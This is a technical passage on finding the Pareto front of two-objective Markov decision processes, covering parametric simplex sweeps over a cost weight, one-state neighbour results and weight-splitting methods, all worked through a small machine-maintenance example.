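Medium is not optimal for any weight. The mixture's weighted return is always 1 higher than medium's, and it is the average of the weighted returns of slow and fast with repair, so at least one of those two policies must also have a higher weighted return than medium. Policies that are optimal for at least one weight are called supported, so medium is unsupported. It is still a corner of the polygon, but on the lower side, where the weighted return is smallest.

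An unsupported policy that no deterministic policy dominates must lie in a triangular gap beneath the front. Between slow and fast with repair, the gap is the triangle with corners (0, 4), (2, 8) and (2, 4). Searching a finer grid of weights will never find a policy there.

This matters if the decision-maker cannot randomise. Grand-Clément gives the example of medical treatment, where it may be hard to explain why a patient's treatment was chosen at random. An owner who wants a deterministic policy with a cost of at most 1 should choose medium, which produces 5, over slow, which produces 4.

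Papers differ on which policies count as efficient. Mifrani and Noll call a policy efficient only if no deterministic or randomised policy dominates it, so the medium policy would not qualify. A search that compares deterministic policies only with each other would keep it.

A supported policy's return need not be at a corner of the polygon. When returns are long-run averages, the policies slow, medium and fast with repair are at (0, 2), (0.5, 2.5) and (1, 3), on a line of slope 1. Medium is in the middle of a side, so it is optimal only at λ = 1.

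### Neighbouring corners usually differ in one state

Going from right to left along the machine's front, the owner first switches from run to repair in Worn, and then from fast to slow in Good. Each step changes the action in a single state, so it leads to a neighbouring policy. If this is true in general, finding the next corner only requires checking the current policy's neighbours. With 20 states and two actions in each, that is 20 policies out of more than a million.

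Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that the policies at the two ends of any edge on the boundary of the achievable returns "almost surely" differ in one state, meaning for all transition probabilities and rewards except a set of measure zero. Their proof applies to discounted returns when every state has a positive chance of being the starting state.

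Their proof compares two ways of getting from one end of an edge to the other. All policies on the edge are optimal for the same weight. If the two end policies are the only deterministic ones on the edge, every optimal policy that uses only the current state blends the two, choosing the first policy's action with probability β in each state and the second policy's action otherwise. As β goes from 0 to 1, the returns of these blends must trace out the edge, which is a straight line.

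If the two policies differ in one state, the path is straight. For example, blending slow with repair and fast with repair gives returns on the side between (0, 4) and (2, 8). If they differ in more than one state, the path bends in almost every process. Slow with repair, at (0, 4), and fast with run, at (3, 9), differ in both states. Choosing between their actions with a fair coin in every period gives (1.5, 6.75), while the midpoint of the straight segment is (1.5, 6.5). Li and colleagues show that a straight path would require the transition probabilities or rewards to satisfy extra equations, which almost no process satisfies.

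If exactly two deterministic policies are optimal from every state at a given weight λ, they differ in only one state. When two policies are both optimal, both of their actions are best choices in each state, so any policy that takes one or the other in each state is also optimal. Two policies that differ in two states therefore come with two more optimal policies, each one change away from both. A difference in two states also requires the decision-maker to be indifferent in both states at the same λ, which gives two equations in one unknown.

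Luo and Pappas prove a one-state result for long-run averages in unichain processes, without "almost surely". They count constraints. With n states and m actions in each, the polytope has nm variables, and two corners are joined by an edge if they satisfy nm − 1 independent constraints exactly. All corners satisfy the n independent equations. In a state where two deterministic policies agree, they share m − 1 unused actions, and in a state where they differ, they share m − 2. If they differ in k states, the total is

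n + (n − k)(m − 1) + k(m − 2) = nm − k,

so an edge joins them only if k = 1.

A policy's action in a state it never reaches does not affect the occupancy measure, so several policies can share a corner. The theorem then holds for a suitable choice among them. With discounting and a start in Good, for example, "slow with run" and "fast with repair" are at the two ends of a side but differ in both states. However, "slow with repair" has the same corner as "slow with run" and differs from "fast with repair" only in Good. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring that the process can start in every state.

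### Adjacent before and after projection

The two theorems are about different shapes. Luo and Pappas count constraints in the polytope of occupancy measures, while Li and colleagues consider the set of returns that this polytope projects onto. Two corners can be adjacent in one shape but not in the other.

An edge of the polytope does not always become a side of the polygon. "Slow with run" and "fast with run" differ in one state, and an edge of the tetrahedron joins them. In the plane of returns, this edge becomes the diagonal from (0, 4) to (3, 9), and the point for "fast with repair" lies above it. Two policies that differ in only one state therefore need not be adjacent on the front.

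A side of the polygon may also be the projection of a face of the polytope larger than an edge. Suppose that a fair coin toss determines in each period whether the process is in state A or state B. In either state, the action "on" produces an output of 1 at a cost of 1, and "off" produces no output at no cost. This process is unichain. Its long-run average returns are (0, 0) for off in both states, (½, ½) for on in just one of them and (1, 1) for on in both. The polytope is a square, and each of its edges changes the action in one state, as the theorem requires. But the square projects onto a segment of slope 1, whose ends come from opposite corners of the square. At λ = 1, the optimal action therefore changes in both states at once.

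Luo and Pappas say in their abstract that the policies at adjacent corners of the front differ in exactly one state. They prove this for the polytope, but the coin example shows that for the front it holds only "almost surely".

A small change removes the coincidence. If "on" gives an output of 1.5 in state B, the front runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.75) and then to (1, 1.25), with slopes 1.5 and 1, and each step changes the action in one state. But exact coincidences are more common in practice than "almost surely" suggests, because modelers often use round numbers and include several identical machines or sensors.

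The policies that are optimal at a breakpoint form a face of the polytope, and any two corners of a face are connected by a path along its edges. Therefore, even with a coincidence, adjacent corners of the front are connected by a chain of deterministic policies, each differing from the next in one state and all optimal at the same weight.

An earlier result on splitting policies also produces chains of this kind. In 2008, Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum showed in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* that, for discounted returns, the occupancy measure of any policy is a weighted average of those of a sequence of deterministic policies, each differing from the next in exactly one state. If the original policy uses *m* more actions than a deterministic policy, the sequence needs at most *m* + 1 policies. Feinberg and Shwartz had proved in 1996 that such an average exists, but without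 the one-state property.

Some policies in the sequence may get a weight of zero. Denardo and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, much like the coin process except that the first toss fixes the state permanently. A policy that chooses each action with equal probability in both states is at the centre of the square. To reach it, the sequence must run from one corner to the opposite one, with weights ½, 0 and ½.

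## Sweeping the weight from one breakpoint to the next

With six policies, the machine's owner can plot every point and pick out the corners by eye. Larger processes have far too many policies for this, so a practical method has to find the corners without listing every policy. One exact method starts from the best policy at λ = 0, finds the next higher weight at which another action becomes as good as the current one, switches to that action and continues from there.

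### How long a policy stays optimal

The advantage of action a in state s is the gain from taking a now and then following the current policy π, compared with following π from the start. At weight λ it equals

r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ V(s′) − λC(s′) ] − [ V(s) − λC(s) ],

where V(s) and C(s) are the returns of π from s. Separating the terms that contain λ from the rest turns this into −p + λq, with

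p = V(s) − r(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

q = C(s) − c(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) C(s′).

Using action a once gives up output p and saves cost q, either of which can be negative. Solving two linear systems, one for V and one for C, gives p and q for every action. Neither system contains the weight, so the same solutions give the advantages at all weights.

The policy fast with run is optimal at λ = 0. Its output is 9 from Good and 6 from Worn, and its cost is 3 from Good and 4 from Worn. Repairing once in Worn and then returning to this policy yields an output of 0 + ½ × 9 = 4.5 instead of 6, and a cost of 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.5 instead of 4. Repair therefore loses p = 1.5 in output and saves q = 1.5 in cost, so its advantage is −1.5 + 1.5λ, which is negative for λ < 1 and reaches zero at λ = 1.

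By the Bellman equation, a policy is optimal from every state exactly when no action has a positive advantage. Suppose π is optimal at the current weight. As λ rises, an action with q ≤ 0 cannot become better than the action π takes. If q > 0, the action's advantage rises steadily and reaches zero at λ = p/q. The policy therefore stays optimal until λ reaches the smallest of these ratios.

Actions with q < 0 set the lower end of the interval in the same way. For fast with repair, the advantage of run is 1 − λ, which is positive below λ = 1. As λ increases from 1, the first action whose advantage reaches zero is slow, at λ = 2. The owner can therefore find that the policy is optimal from λ = 1 to λ = 2 without computing any other policy's returns.

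### The procedure

The full sweep repeats this calculation after each switch:

```
λ ← 0
π ← a policy with the highest output and, among those, the lowest cost
repeat
    solve the linear systems for V and C under π
    for every state s and every action a other than π(s)
        compute p and q
    if no action has q > 0
        record π as optimal from λ upwards, and stop
    choose the state s and action a with q > 0 and the smallest p/q
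    record π as optimal from λ to p/q
    λ ← p/q
    π(s) ← a
```

For the machine, the sweep evaluates three policies:

| Current policy | Other action | p | q | Advantage | Zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast with run | repair | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 + 1.5λ | 1 |
| | slow | 2.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 + 1.5λ | 5/3 |
| | medium | 2 | 1 | −2 + λ | 2 |
| fast with repair | slow | 2 | 1 | −2 + λ | 2 |
| | medium | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 + 0.5λ | 3 |
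| | run | −1 | −1 | 1 − λ | 1 |
| slow with repair | medium | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5λ | 1 |
| | fast | −3 | −1.5 | 3 − 1.5λ | 2 |
| | run | −2 | −1.5 | 2 − 1.5λ | 4/3 |

The advantage of repair reaches zero first, so the action in Worn changes to repair at λ = 1. Under the new policy (fast in Good, repair in Worn), the advantage of slow is the next to reach zero, so the action in Good changes to slow at λ = 2. Under the policy that results, the other three actions all have a negative q, so their advantages fall as λ increases. None is above zero at λ = 2, so the policy doesn't change again.

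Only the smallest ratio in each round is a breakpoint. The others can change after the switch, because it changes what follows each action. Under fast with run, slow would match fast at λ = 5/3. But the policy switches from run to repair before then, which makes fast more attractive, so slow matches fast only at λ = 2. Medium's ratio rises from 2 to 3 for the same reason. Ratios can also fall. In the machine without a fast setting, repair's ratio falls from 7/5 under medium with run to 4/3 after the switch to slow at λ = 1.

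### Why the new policy is optimal next

At the breakpoint the new action has an advantage of zero, so the old policy's weighted values, V(s) − λC(s), also solve the new policy's equations. Those equations have only one solution, so at that weight the two policies have the same weighted value from every state, and every action has the same advantage under both. No advantage is positive, so the new policy is optimal at the breakpoint. At λ = 2, for example, medium's advantage is −0.5 and run's is −1, whether the machine runs fast or slow when Good.

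Above the breakpoint, the action just dropped has a negative advantage under the new policy. This is because, when two policies differ in one state, each policy's action there has an advantage under the other policy, and these two advantages have opposite signs. For example, repair's advantage under the policy fast with run is −1.5 + 1.5λ, and run's advantage under fast with repair is 1 − λ, so for λ > 1 the first is positive and the second is negative. If no other action had an advantage of zero at the breakpoint, the new policy is the only optimal one just above it.

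Gast, Gaujal and Khun (2022), in *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time*, prove that advantages carry over in this way for long-run averages, in processes with an active and a passive action and a penalty λ for each active step. They use the fact to shorten the calculation. In the notation above, their formula for the weight at which an action draws level is

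current weight + (amount by which its advantage is below zero) / q.

At λ = 1, slow and medium are both at −1. Under fast with repair, q is 1 for slow and 0.5 for medium, so they reach zero at λ = 1 + 1/1 = 2 and λ = 1 + 1/0.5 = 3. Only q has to be computed from the new policy, and q depends only on C, so each step after the first round needs one linear system instead of two.

### The parametric simplex method

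The same procedure works for linear programs in general and is older than most of the theory of Markov decision processes. Saaty and Gass (1954), in *Parametric Objective Function (Part 1)*, described how to find the interval of λ on which a solution is optimal, and then a new solution whose interval shares a single endpoint with the old one. Gass and Saaty (1955), in *The computational algorithm for the parametric objective function*, gave the details for two objectives whose relative weight varies. Yuden, Nemesch and Ruzika (2026), in *Parametric Biobjective Linear Programming*, count Gass and Saaty among the first to study this problem.

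Their method extends the simplex method, which solves a linear program by moving from corner to corner of the feasible set. At each corner it keeps a basis, which is a set of as many variables as there are equations, and all other variables are zero. Each step, called a pivot, brings one variable into the basis and removes another. The choice of which variable to bring in depends on the reduced cost of each variable outside the basis, which is the change in the objective per unit of that variable after the variables in the basis have adjusted to keep the equations true.

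In the occupancy program, these terms have direct translations. There is one equation per state, and a basis contains the variable x(s, a) for one action in each state, so a basis is a deterministic policy. The reduced cost of x(s, a) is

r(s, a) − λc(s, a) − v(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), with v = V − λC,

which is the advantage of a in s. When a new action enters the basis, the current action in the same state must leave, because every state keeps exactly one. A pivot is therefore a switch to a neighbouring policy, and the sweep is the parametric simplex method applied to the occupancy program.

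Descriptions of the method often state the choice as a ratio of two reduced costs. *Benders Decomposition for Bi-objective Linear Programs* (Raith, Lusby and Sohrabi Yousefkhan, 2022) starts from the best solution for the first objective, then brings in the variable that most improves the second objective per unit of loss in the first. For the machine, this ratio is the saving in cost per unit of output given up, or q/p. Under fast with run, it is 1 for repair, 0.6 for slow and 0.5 for medium. The choice with the largest q/p has the smallest positive p/q, so this rule also selects repair. The method stops when no variable can improve the second objective. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, apply the same rule to occupancy programs for discounted and long-run average returns, with worst-case performance as one of the two objectives.

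The method has also long been used in bandit problems. *A (2/3)n^3 fast-pivoting algorithm for the Gittins index and optimal stopping* (2007) credits Kallenberg (1986) with proposing to compute Gittins indices by parametric linear programming. A Gittins index is a number attached to each state of a project, which a decision-maker uses to choose which of several projects to work on when the idle ones do not change. Niño-Mora (2020), in *A fast-pivoting algorithm for Whittle’s restless bandit index*, extends the approach to restless bandits, maximising reward minus λ times resource use. In an indexable bandit, the optimal action in each state switches from active to passive at one value of λ, called the state's Whittle index, so the breakpoints of the sweep are the indices.

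### Ties

Policies can tie at λ = 0, where the sweep starts. Suppose running the worn machine produced 2 per period instead of 3. Fast with run and fast with repair would then both have outputs of 8 from Good and 4 from Worn, so either could be the starting policy. Repair costs less, so only fast with repair is optimal just above zero. The rule in the pseudocode, which Xu and Mannor also use, picks the lower-cost policy. Starting from fast with run does little harm, because repair has p = 0 and q = 1.5, so its ratio is 0 and the first step switches to it without raising the weight.

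Ties can also occur later. In the coin process from the previous section, where "on" gives an output of 1 at a cost of 1 in either state, switching to "off" has a ratio of 1 in both. After the sweep switches one state to "off" at λ = 1, the other state's ratio is still 1, so the sweep switches that state at the same weight. The policy in between is optimal only at that weight. The order of the switches affects which intermediate policy appears on the list but not the breakpoints or the optimal total.

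*A general parametric analysis approach and its implication to sensitivity analysis* (Monteiro and Mehrotra, 1996) handles such ties without choosing an order. Its algorithm for linear programs alternates between two problems. The first finds how far the current solution remains optimal. The second finds a solution, among all those optimal at the resulting breakpoint, that gives the slope of the next straight piece. For a Markov decision process, the second problem means keeping only the actions with zero advantage at the breakpoint and minimising cost with them. This is an ordinary Markov decision process with one objective, and its solution may differ from the old policy in many states. In the coin process, the solution turns both states off together.

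Such coincidences are called degeneracy. Rudloff, Ulus and Vanderbei (2015), in *A Parametric Simplex Algorithm for Linear Vector Optimization Problems*, distinguish two forms. In primal degeneracy, a pivot changes the basis but not the solution. This happens when the machine always starts in Good and a pivot replaces "slow with run" by "slow with repair", because the machine never reaches Worn under either policy. In dual degeneracy, different solutions have the same returns. In the coin process, "on only in A" and "on only in B" have different occupancy measures but the same long-run averages, (½, ½).

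Primal degeneracy matters because it can make a simplex method cycle, endlessly repeating a series of pivots that leave the solution unchanged and lead back to an earlier basis. Bland's rule (1977) prevents cycling in ordinary linear programming by always choosing the lowest-numbered eligible variable. *Suboptimal Solution Path Algorithm for Support Vector Machine* (2011), which follows the solutions of a different parametric problem, notes that this approach may have to try every possible pattern in the worst case.

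For discounted Markov decision processes, the sweep cannot cycle, even without a special rule to prevent it. Every switch brings in an action with q > 0 and lowers the expected cost from each state by q times the discounted number of visits that the new policy makes to the changed state. That number is never negative, and it is at least 1 from the changed state itself. The sum of C(s) over all states therefore falls at every switch, including switches that leave λ unchanged, so no policy can appear twice. Since there are finitely many policies, the sweep must stop.

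This argument uses the returns from every state, even if the process always starts in the same one. A user who solves the occupancy program with a general linear-programming package can get the same protection by giving every state a positive starting probability. The resulting policies are optimal from every state, including the true starting state. However, the list may include breakpoints that do not matter for that state, such as λ = 4/3 for the machine without a fast setting when it starts in Good.

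### Exact fractions and rounding

If the rewards, costs, transition probabilities and discount factor are all fractions, the solutions of the linear systems are fractions too, and so is every breakpoint. A program can therefore store each number as a pair of whole numbers and run the sweep without rounding, so it can tell for certain whether two ratios are equal.

Rounded decimals cannot reliably identify ties. Suppose that in the coin process "on" gave an output of 0.3 at a cost of 0.1 in state A, and an output of 3 at a cost of 1 in state B. Both states should switch at λ = 3, but in standard double-precision arithmetic 0.3 divided by 0.1 is 2.9999999999999996, so the program would report two breakpoints with a tiny interval between them. Rounding can also make an advantage that should be zero slightly positive, so that an optimal policy looks suboptimal.

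Exact arithmetic is slower because the whole numbers grow with the number of states. By standard bounds on determinants, the denominators can have about 5,300 digits in a process with 1,000 states whose discounted transition probabilities have five decimal places. It is faster to run the sweep in rounded arithmetic and check the result exactly. For each policy on the list, the check solves for V and C in fractions and tests the advantages at the two ends of the policy's interval. Each advantage is a straight line in λ, so if it is at most zero at both ends, it is at most zero in between. The last interval has no upper end, so there the check tests that every advantage is at most zero at the lower end and that no q is positive.

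### The cost of one step

With n states and m actions per state, solving a linear system from scratch takes about (2/3)n³ arithmetic operations. The systems for V and C have the same coefficient matrix, so solving the second adds only on the order of n² operations. Computing p and q for all actions takes on the order of n²m operations.

Most of the heavy computation can be avoided after the first step. A switch in one state changes only one row of the coefficient matrix, so the Sherman–Morrison formula can update the inverse, which takes on the order of n² operations. For 1,000 states, this means a few million operations instead of about 670 million. The formula requires the new matrix to have an inverse. *Conditions for indexability of restless bandits and an O(K^3) algorithm* (2020) points out that discounting guarantees this for every policy. With long-run averages, the inverse does not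 exist if the new policy has more than one group of states in which the process can settle. The algorithm of Gast and colleagues then stops and reports the problem.

In an indexable bandit, each of the n states switches once, so the sweep has n steps. Gast and colleagues calculate that inverting a matrix afresh at each step would take on the order of n⁴ operations in total. With updates, their algorithm needs about (2/3)n³ operations after solving an initial linear system. Niño-Mora reached the same count for a narrower class of bandits. A complete sweep with n breakpoints therefore takes little more computation than solving two linear systems. Gast and colleagues reduce the total to the order of n to the power 2.5286 by recomputing the inverse at regular intervals with fast matrix multiplication. Their program takes less than a second for 1,000 states and less than ten minutes for 15,000.

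These totals do not hold for every process with two actions, because a state can switch more than once. In a three-state example from Gast and colleagues, state 3 is the first to become passive, but at λ = 0.7 it is the only active state. Their algorithm stops when a state switches back to an earlier action, since the bandit is then not indexable. The general sweep makes the switch and continues. Each step still takes the same amount of computation, but the number of steps can exceed n. The section "How many breakpoints there can be" covers how large it can get.

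### Searching among neighbouring policies

Li and colleagues turn their one-state theorem into an algorithm for any number of objectives. It solves the process once, for some set of positive weights, to find a first corner of the Pareto front. It then evaluates every neighbouring policy, discards those that another neighbour dominates, and computes the convex hull of the remaining points and the current corner. Any side or face of this hull that touches the current corner and passes a test for Pareto optimality belongs to the front. The algorithm adds the other corners of these sides or faces to a queue and repeats the search from each until the queue is empty.

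With S states and A actions in each, a corner has S(A − 1) neighbours. The machine has three actions in Good and two in Worn, so each policy has 2 + 1 = 3 neighbours. For fast with run, at (3, 9), they are:

| Neighbour | Point (C, V) | Output given up | Cost saved | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast with repair | (2, 8) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| slow with run | (0, 4) | 5 | 3 | 5/3 |
| medium with run | (1, 5) | 4 | 2 | 2 |

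The slopes equal the ratios p/q from the sweep. Each time a neighbouring policy visits the state where it differs from the current policy, it gives up p units of output and saves q units of cost. Over x discounted visits, it gives up xp units of output and saves xq units of cost, so the slope is xp/xq = p/q. Slow with run, for example, spends 2 discounted periods in Good, so it gives up 2 × 2.5 = 5 units of output and saves 2 × 1.5 = 3 units of cost.

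On the upper side of the polygon, the next corner towards lower cost lies in the direction with the smallest slope, because every other neighbour is below the line through the current corner and the next. With two objectives, the convex hull and the advantage test therefore give the same next policy unless several neighbours share the smallest slope. In that case, the next corner of the hull is the farthest of them, but the sweep may stop at a nearer one and switch again at the same weight.

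The cancellation fails if x is zero. Li and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the process can start in any state. Without that assumption, a neighbour search would miss the breakpoint at 4/3 for the machine without a fast setting when it starts in Good. The sweep finds this breakpoint because it computes advantages in every state.

In tests on processes with 5 and 8 states, three objectives and 5 to 7 actions per state, the algorithm always found every face of the true front. The comparison method computed the convex hull of all non-dominated deterministic policies, and its running time rose steeply with the number of actions. This is unsurprising, since going from 5 to 7 actions in 8 states raises the number of deterministic policies from 390,625 to 5,764,801, but the number of neighbours of each policy only from 32 to 48.

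With four objectives, Li and colleagues compared their algorithm with optimistic linear support, which repeatedly solves the process at newly chosen weights. Both were fast on the smallest processes, but the running time of optimistic linear support grew much more as the numbers of states and actions increased. For a front with N corners and D objectives, their formulas for the total work, up to constant factors, are

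neighbour search: solve + N × [ S(A − 1) × evaluate + prune + hull ]

optimistic linear support: N²D + N × [ choose weight + solve + evaluate ],

where "solve" is the work of finding an optimal policy for one set of weights, "evaluate" is the work of computing one policy's returns, and "prune" is the work of discarding dominated neighbours.

According to Li and colleagues, their method has an advantage because solving a process takes much more computation than evaluating a policy. But their method evaluates S(A − 1) neighbouring policies at each corner, which is 48 policies for 8 states and 7 actions. Policy iteration, a standard way to solve a process, alternates evaluations with improvements and often finishes within a few rounds, so solving afresh can take less computation than evaluating 48 neighbours separately. The gain they measured with four objectives may come more from the work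 of choosing new weights, which grows with the number of corners and objectives. They report no timings for two objectives, where the advantage test makes separate evaluations unnecessary because the current policy's returns alone give p and q for all S(A − 1) neighbours.

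## Solving at chosen weights, and solving for all weights at once

The sweep needs the transition probabilities and the current policy's returns from every state. Often a planner has only a program that takes a weight and returns a best policy with its output and cost. The planner can still find every breakpoint with this program by choosing the weights well. Alternatively, the planner can rewrite the program to handle all weights in one run by storing linear functions of λ where the ordinary method stores numbers.

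### Splitting an interval where two lines cross

Suppose the owner wants all breakpoints between λ = 0 and λ = 3 for a machine that starts Good. The owner first solves at the two ends. Fast with run is optimal at λ = 0, and its line is 9 − 3λ. Slow is optimal at λ = 3, and its line is 4. These lines cross at λ = 5/3, so the owner solves there next. Fast with repair is better than both policies at 5/3, so the owner splits the interval there and treats each half in the same way. If no policy had been better, 5/3 would have been the only breakpoint.

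| Solve at | Best policy | Best total | Height of the crossing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fast with run | 9 | | left end |
| 3 | slow | 4 | | right end |
| 5/3 | fast with repair | 14/3 | 4 | new line, so split |
| 1 | fast with run or fast with repair | 6 | 6 | breakpoint |
| 2 | fast with repair or slow | 4 | 4 | breakpoint |

Nemesch and colleagues call this the Eisner–Severance method, after two researchers who studied how to divide records in shared databases. Nauss developed a similar method in 1975 for the knapsack problem, which asks which items to pack under a weight limit. Researchers in multi-objective optimisation arrived at it independently and call it the dichotomic approach. They usually describe it in the plane of returns, where the weight 5/3 is the slope of the segment from (0, 4) to (3, 9). Solving at that weight finds the achievable point farthest above the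 segment, (2, 8).

Roijers and colleagues write in their survey that covering all weights with finitely many single-objective runs might be possible, but would be a nontrivial result. This recursion covers all weights with finitely many runs when there are two objectives.

To see why it works, let π be optimal at a and σ optimal at b, with a < b, and let their lines cross at c between a and b. The envelope v is never below either line. Suppose v(c) equals the height of the crossing. Then v meets π's line at both a and c. Because v is convex, it cannot rise above that line between those weights, so π is optimal from a to c. By the same argument, σ is optimal from c to b, so c is the only breakpoint between a and b.

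If v(c) is higher than the crossing, the solver returns a policy whose line is above those of π and σ at c. This policy is not already on the list. A policy τ found at some weight d beyond b is no better than σ at b and no worse than σ at d. The difference between two lines is a line, so τ is also no better than σ at c. The same reasoning rules out policies found to the left of a. Every split therefore adds a new line, and because there are only finitely many lines, the splitting eventually stops.

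The recursion compares totals from one starting state or from one probability distribution over starting states. If the machine without a fast setting starts in Good, the recursion finds the breakpoint at 1 but misses the one at 4/3. If a coin toss decides the starting state, the first crossing is at 5/4, and the next two solves confirm the breakpoints at 1 and 4/3.

### Counting the solves

Let B be the smallest number of policies that covers the whole interval, and assume B is at least 2. Finding the B lines takes B solves, and confirming the B − 1 breakpoints takes B − 1 more, for a total of 2B − 1. For the machine, B = 3, so the total is five. Nemesch and colleagues give 2B − 1 as the minimum number of solves and 3B − 2 as the maximum. The number is exactly 2B − 1 when the solver returns only policies whose lines form a piece of the envelope.

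Extra solves occur when the solver returns a policy whose line touches the envelope at only one point. With long-run averages, fast with run and fast with repair both produce 3 at λ = 0. If the solver returns fast with run, whose line is 3 − 2λ, the first crossing with slow is at 1/2. Solving there finds fast with repair, and one more solve confirms the breakpoint at 1. Two policies cover the interval, so these four solves are the maximum.

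If the solver also reports advantages, the ratio test from the previous section gives the whole optimality interval of each policy it returns, and no further solves may be needed to confirm the result. For the machine, solving at weights 0, 3 and 5/3 would be enough.

### Choosing which crossing to try first

Optimistic linear support uses the same crossings, but it always solves next at the one where the possible gain is largest. *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-objective Coordination* (Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek, 2015) applies it to problems in which several agents choose actions together and each payoff depends on only a few of the agents.

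Convexity limits the possible gain, because between two solved weights the envelope cannot rise above the straight segment that joins their totals. After the solves at 0 and 3, that segment has a height of about 6.22 at λ = 5/3 and the crossing has a height of 4, so a new policy could gain at most about 2.22 there. After the solve at 5/3, the possible gain is 0.4 at λ = 1 and 0.5 at λ = 2, so optimistic linear support would try λ = 2 next. An owner who can accept a loss of 0.5 could stop without solving at either weight, since the three policies already found lose at most that much anywhere between 0 and 3.

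Gusfield's algorithm instead works from left to right, using a technique of Megiddo's to find the next breakpoint, λ*. It runs the solver as if λ* were known, keeping every number as a line in λ. Whenever the solver has to compare two such lines, the answer depends on which side of their crossing λ* lies. The algorithm determines this with an ordinary solve at the crossing. If the current policy is still optimal there, λ* is at the crossing or to its right; otherwise, it is to the left. The simulated run produces both λ* and a policy that is optimal at λ*.

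If one solve takes time T and there are B breakpoints, Gusfield's algorithm takes on the order of BT², according to Nemesch and colleagues, whereas the Eisner–Severance method takes on the order of BT. Gusfield's algorithm is of little use for a Markov decision process, because the sweep also moves from left to right and finds the next breakpoint directly from the advantages.

### What a grid of weights can miss

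The simplest alternative is to solve the process at evenly spaced weights. But if the optimal policies at two neighbouring weights differ, these solutions don't show how many breakpoints lie between those weights.

Suppose that in the coin process "on" gives an output of 1.02 in state A and 1.03 in state B, at a cost of 1 in either state. The policy "on only in B" is optimal only for λ between 1.02 and 1.03. A grid with steps of 0.1 misses this policy, because both states are on at λ = 1 and both are off at λ = 1.1. The Eisner–Severance method takes the same two policies and solves at λ = 1.025, where their lines cross. This weight is between 1.02 and 1.03, so the method finds the policy that the grid missed.

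The missed policy would improve the long-run average by at most 0.0025. In general, if two neighbouring grid points are h apart and the costs of their optimal policies differ by D, the better of those two policies is within Dh/4 of the optimum at any weight between the points. A fine grid can therefore approximate the best total well and still miss a policy that is optimal at some weights.

### SPLIT

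Luo and colleagues apply the recursion to Markov decision processes with two long-run average costs, and call the method SPLIT (Structured Pareto Line Intersection Tracing). In their sensor problem, the search starts with weights from 0 to 100,000. At each crossing, SPLIT solves the process by relative value iteration, a form of value iteration for long-run averages. It accepts the crossing as a breakpoint if the optimal total is within 0.001 of the crossing's height. It then solves the process slightly below and slightly above the breakpoint to get the policies on either side, and joins their returns with a straight segment of the Pareto front.

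They explain why they don't find jumps in the transmission frequency by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval whose ends have different frequencies. The frequency is flat almost everywhere, so its value doesn't show where in the interval the jump is. Halving a range of 100,000 until it is shorter than 0.001 takes 27 steps for a single breakpoint, while the crossing of two neighbouring lines gives the breakpoint at once.

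In the experiments, the sensor observed a source with 2 to 12 states. SPLIT took between 58 and 257 solves, rising with the number of states, while the comparison method always took 3,900. That method set 100 limits on the transmission frequency and used bisection to find the right weight for each, at 39 solves per limit. This is a large number of solves for a benchmark, since a grid of weights would take only one per point. But a grid of 257 evenly spaced weights from 0 to 100,000 would have gaps of about 390, too wide to be much use for finding breakpoints near zero.

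The paper describes the resulting front as exact. With a tolerance of 0.001, it is exact only to within 0.001, because SPLIT can miss a policy whose line rises less than 0.001 above the point where its neighbours' lines cross. By convexity, the neighbours then lose at most 0.001 anywhere in that interval. In the machine example, a tolerance of 0.7 would accept 5/3 as the only breakpoint, since the best total there is 14/3, only 2/3 above the crossing value of 4. The two further solves at each breakpoint add no information if the arithmetic is exact, because the proof above already shows which policy is optimal on each side.

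The recursion also misses any breakpoints above the upper end of the range. A planner who knows the model can check whether any other action would lower the cost of the policy found at the upper end. If none would, that policy stays optimal for all higher weights.

### When the solver is not exact

For large problems, a planner may have only an approximate solver, which can make the recursion stop too early. Suppose the solver guarantees at least 6/7 of the best total. At λ = 5/3, it may return slow, worth 4, instead of fast with repair, worth 14/3. Because 4 is also the height of the crossing, the owner would wrongly record a breakpoint at 5/3 and miss the policy that is best for λ from 1 to 2.

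Solver error affects the totals less than the list of policies. If every solve is within δ of the best total, the envelope is at most δ above π's line at a and c, and therefore, by convexity, everywhere between them. So whenever the recursion stops on an interval, the best policy on the list is within δ of the best total at every weight there, however wrong the breakpoints are. For this to hold, the planner should compute each returned policy's output and cost exactly instead of using the solver's estimates.

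Nemesch and colleagues describe a version by Bazgan and colleagues that guarantees a ratio to the optimum. If the solver is always within a factor β of the optimum, then for any chosen ε > 0 the resulting list has an entry within a factor (1 + ε)β of the optimum at every weight. The number of solves grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem and 1/ε. When minimising, the guarantee requires that the optimal total is never negative, and the same condition is needed when maximising. The machine's best total from Worn is 2 − λ for λ above 2, which is negative, so a ratio to the optimum is not meaningful there.

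*Efficiently Constructing Convex Approximation Sets in Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) gives a guarantee of the same form for any number of objectives. With more than two objectives, the algorithm next tries the corners of a polyhedron, which it updates after every solve. An inexact solve can remove a corner that has already been tried, so the algorithm has to examine all the corners of the new polyhedron. *Variational Multi-Objective Coordination* (Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) also solves a series of problems at single weights and bounds the error of its approximate solutions.

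### Running the Bellman recursion on lines

Value iteration, a standard way to solve an ordinary Markov decision process, starts with any list of state values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. One such step is a backup. Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, run the same recursion on sets. In their method, convex hull value iteration, every state and action has a set of return vectors. For two objectives, each vector corresponds to a value line, and a backup does the following:

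1. For each next state, combine the sets of all its actions into one and remove every line that is not highest at any weight.
2. Multiply the lines by the probabilities of the next states and add them, taking one line from each state's set in every possible combination.
3. Multiply the result by γ, add r − λc for the current action, and prune again.

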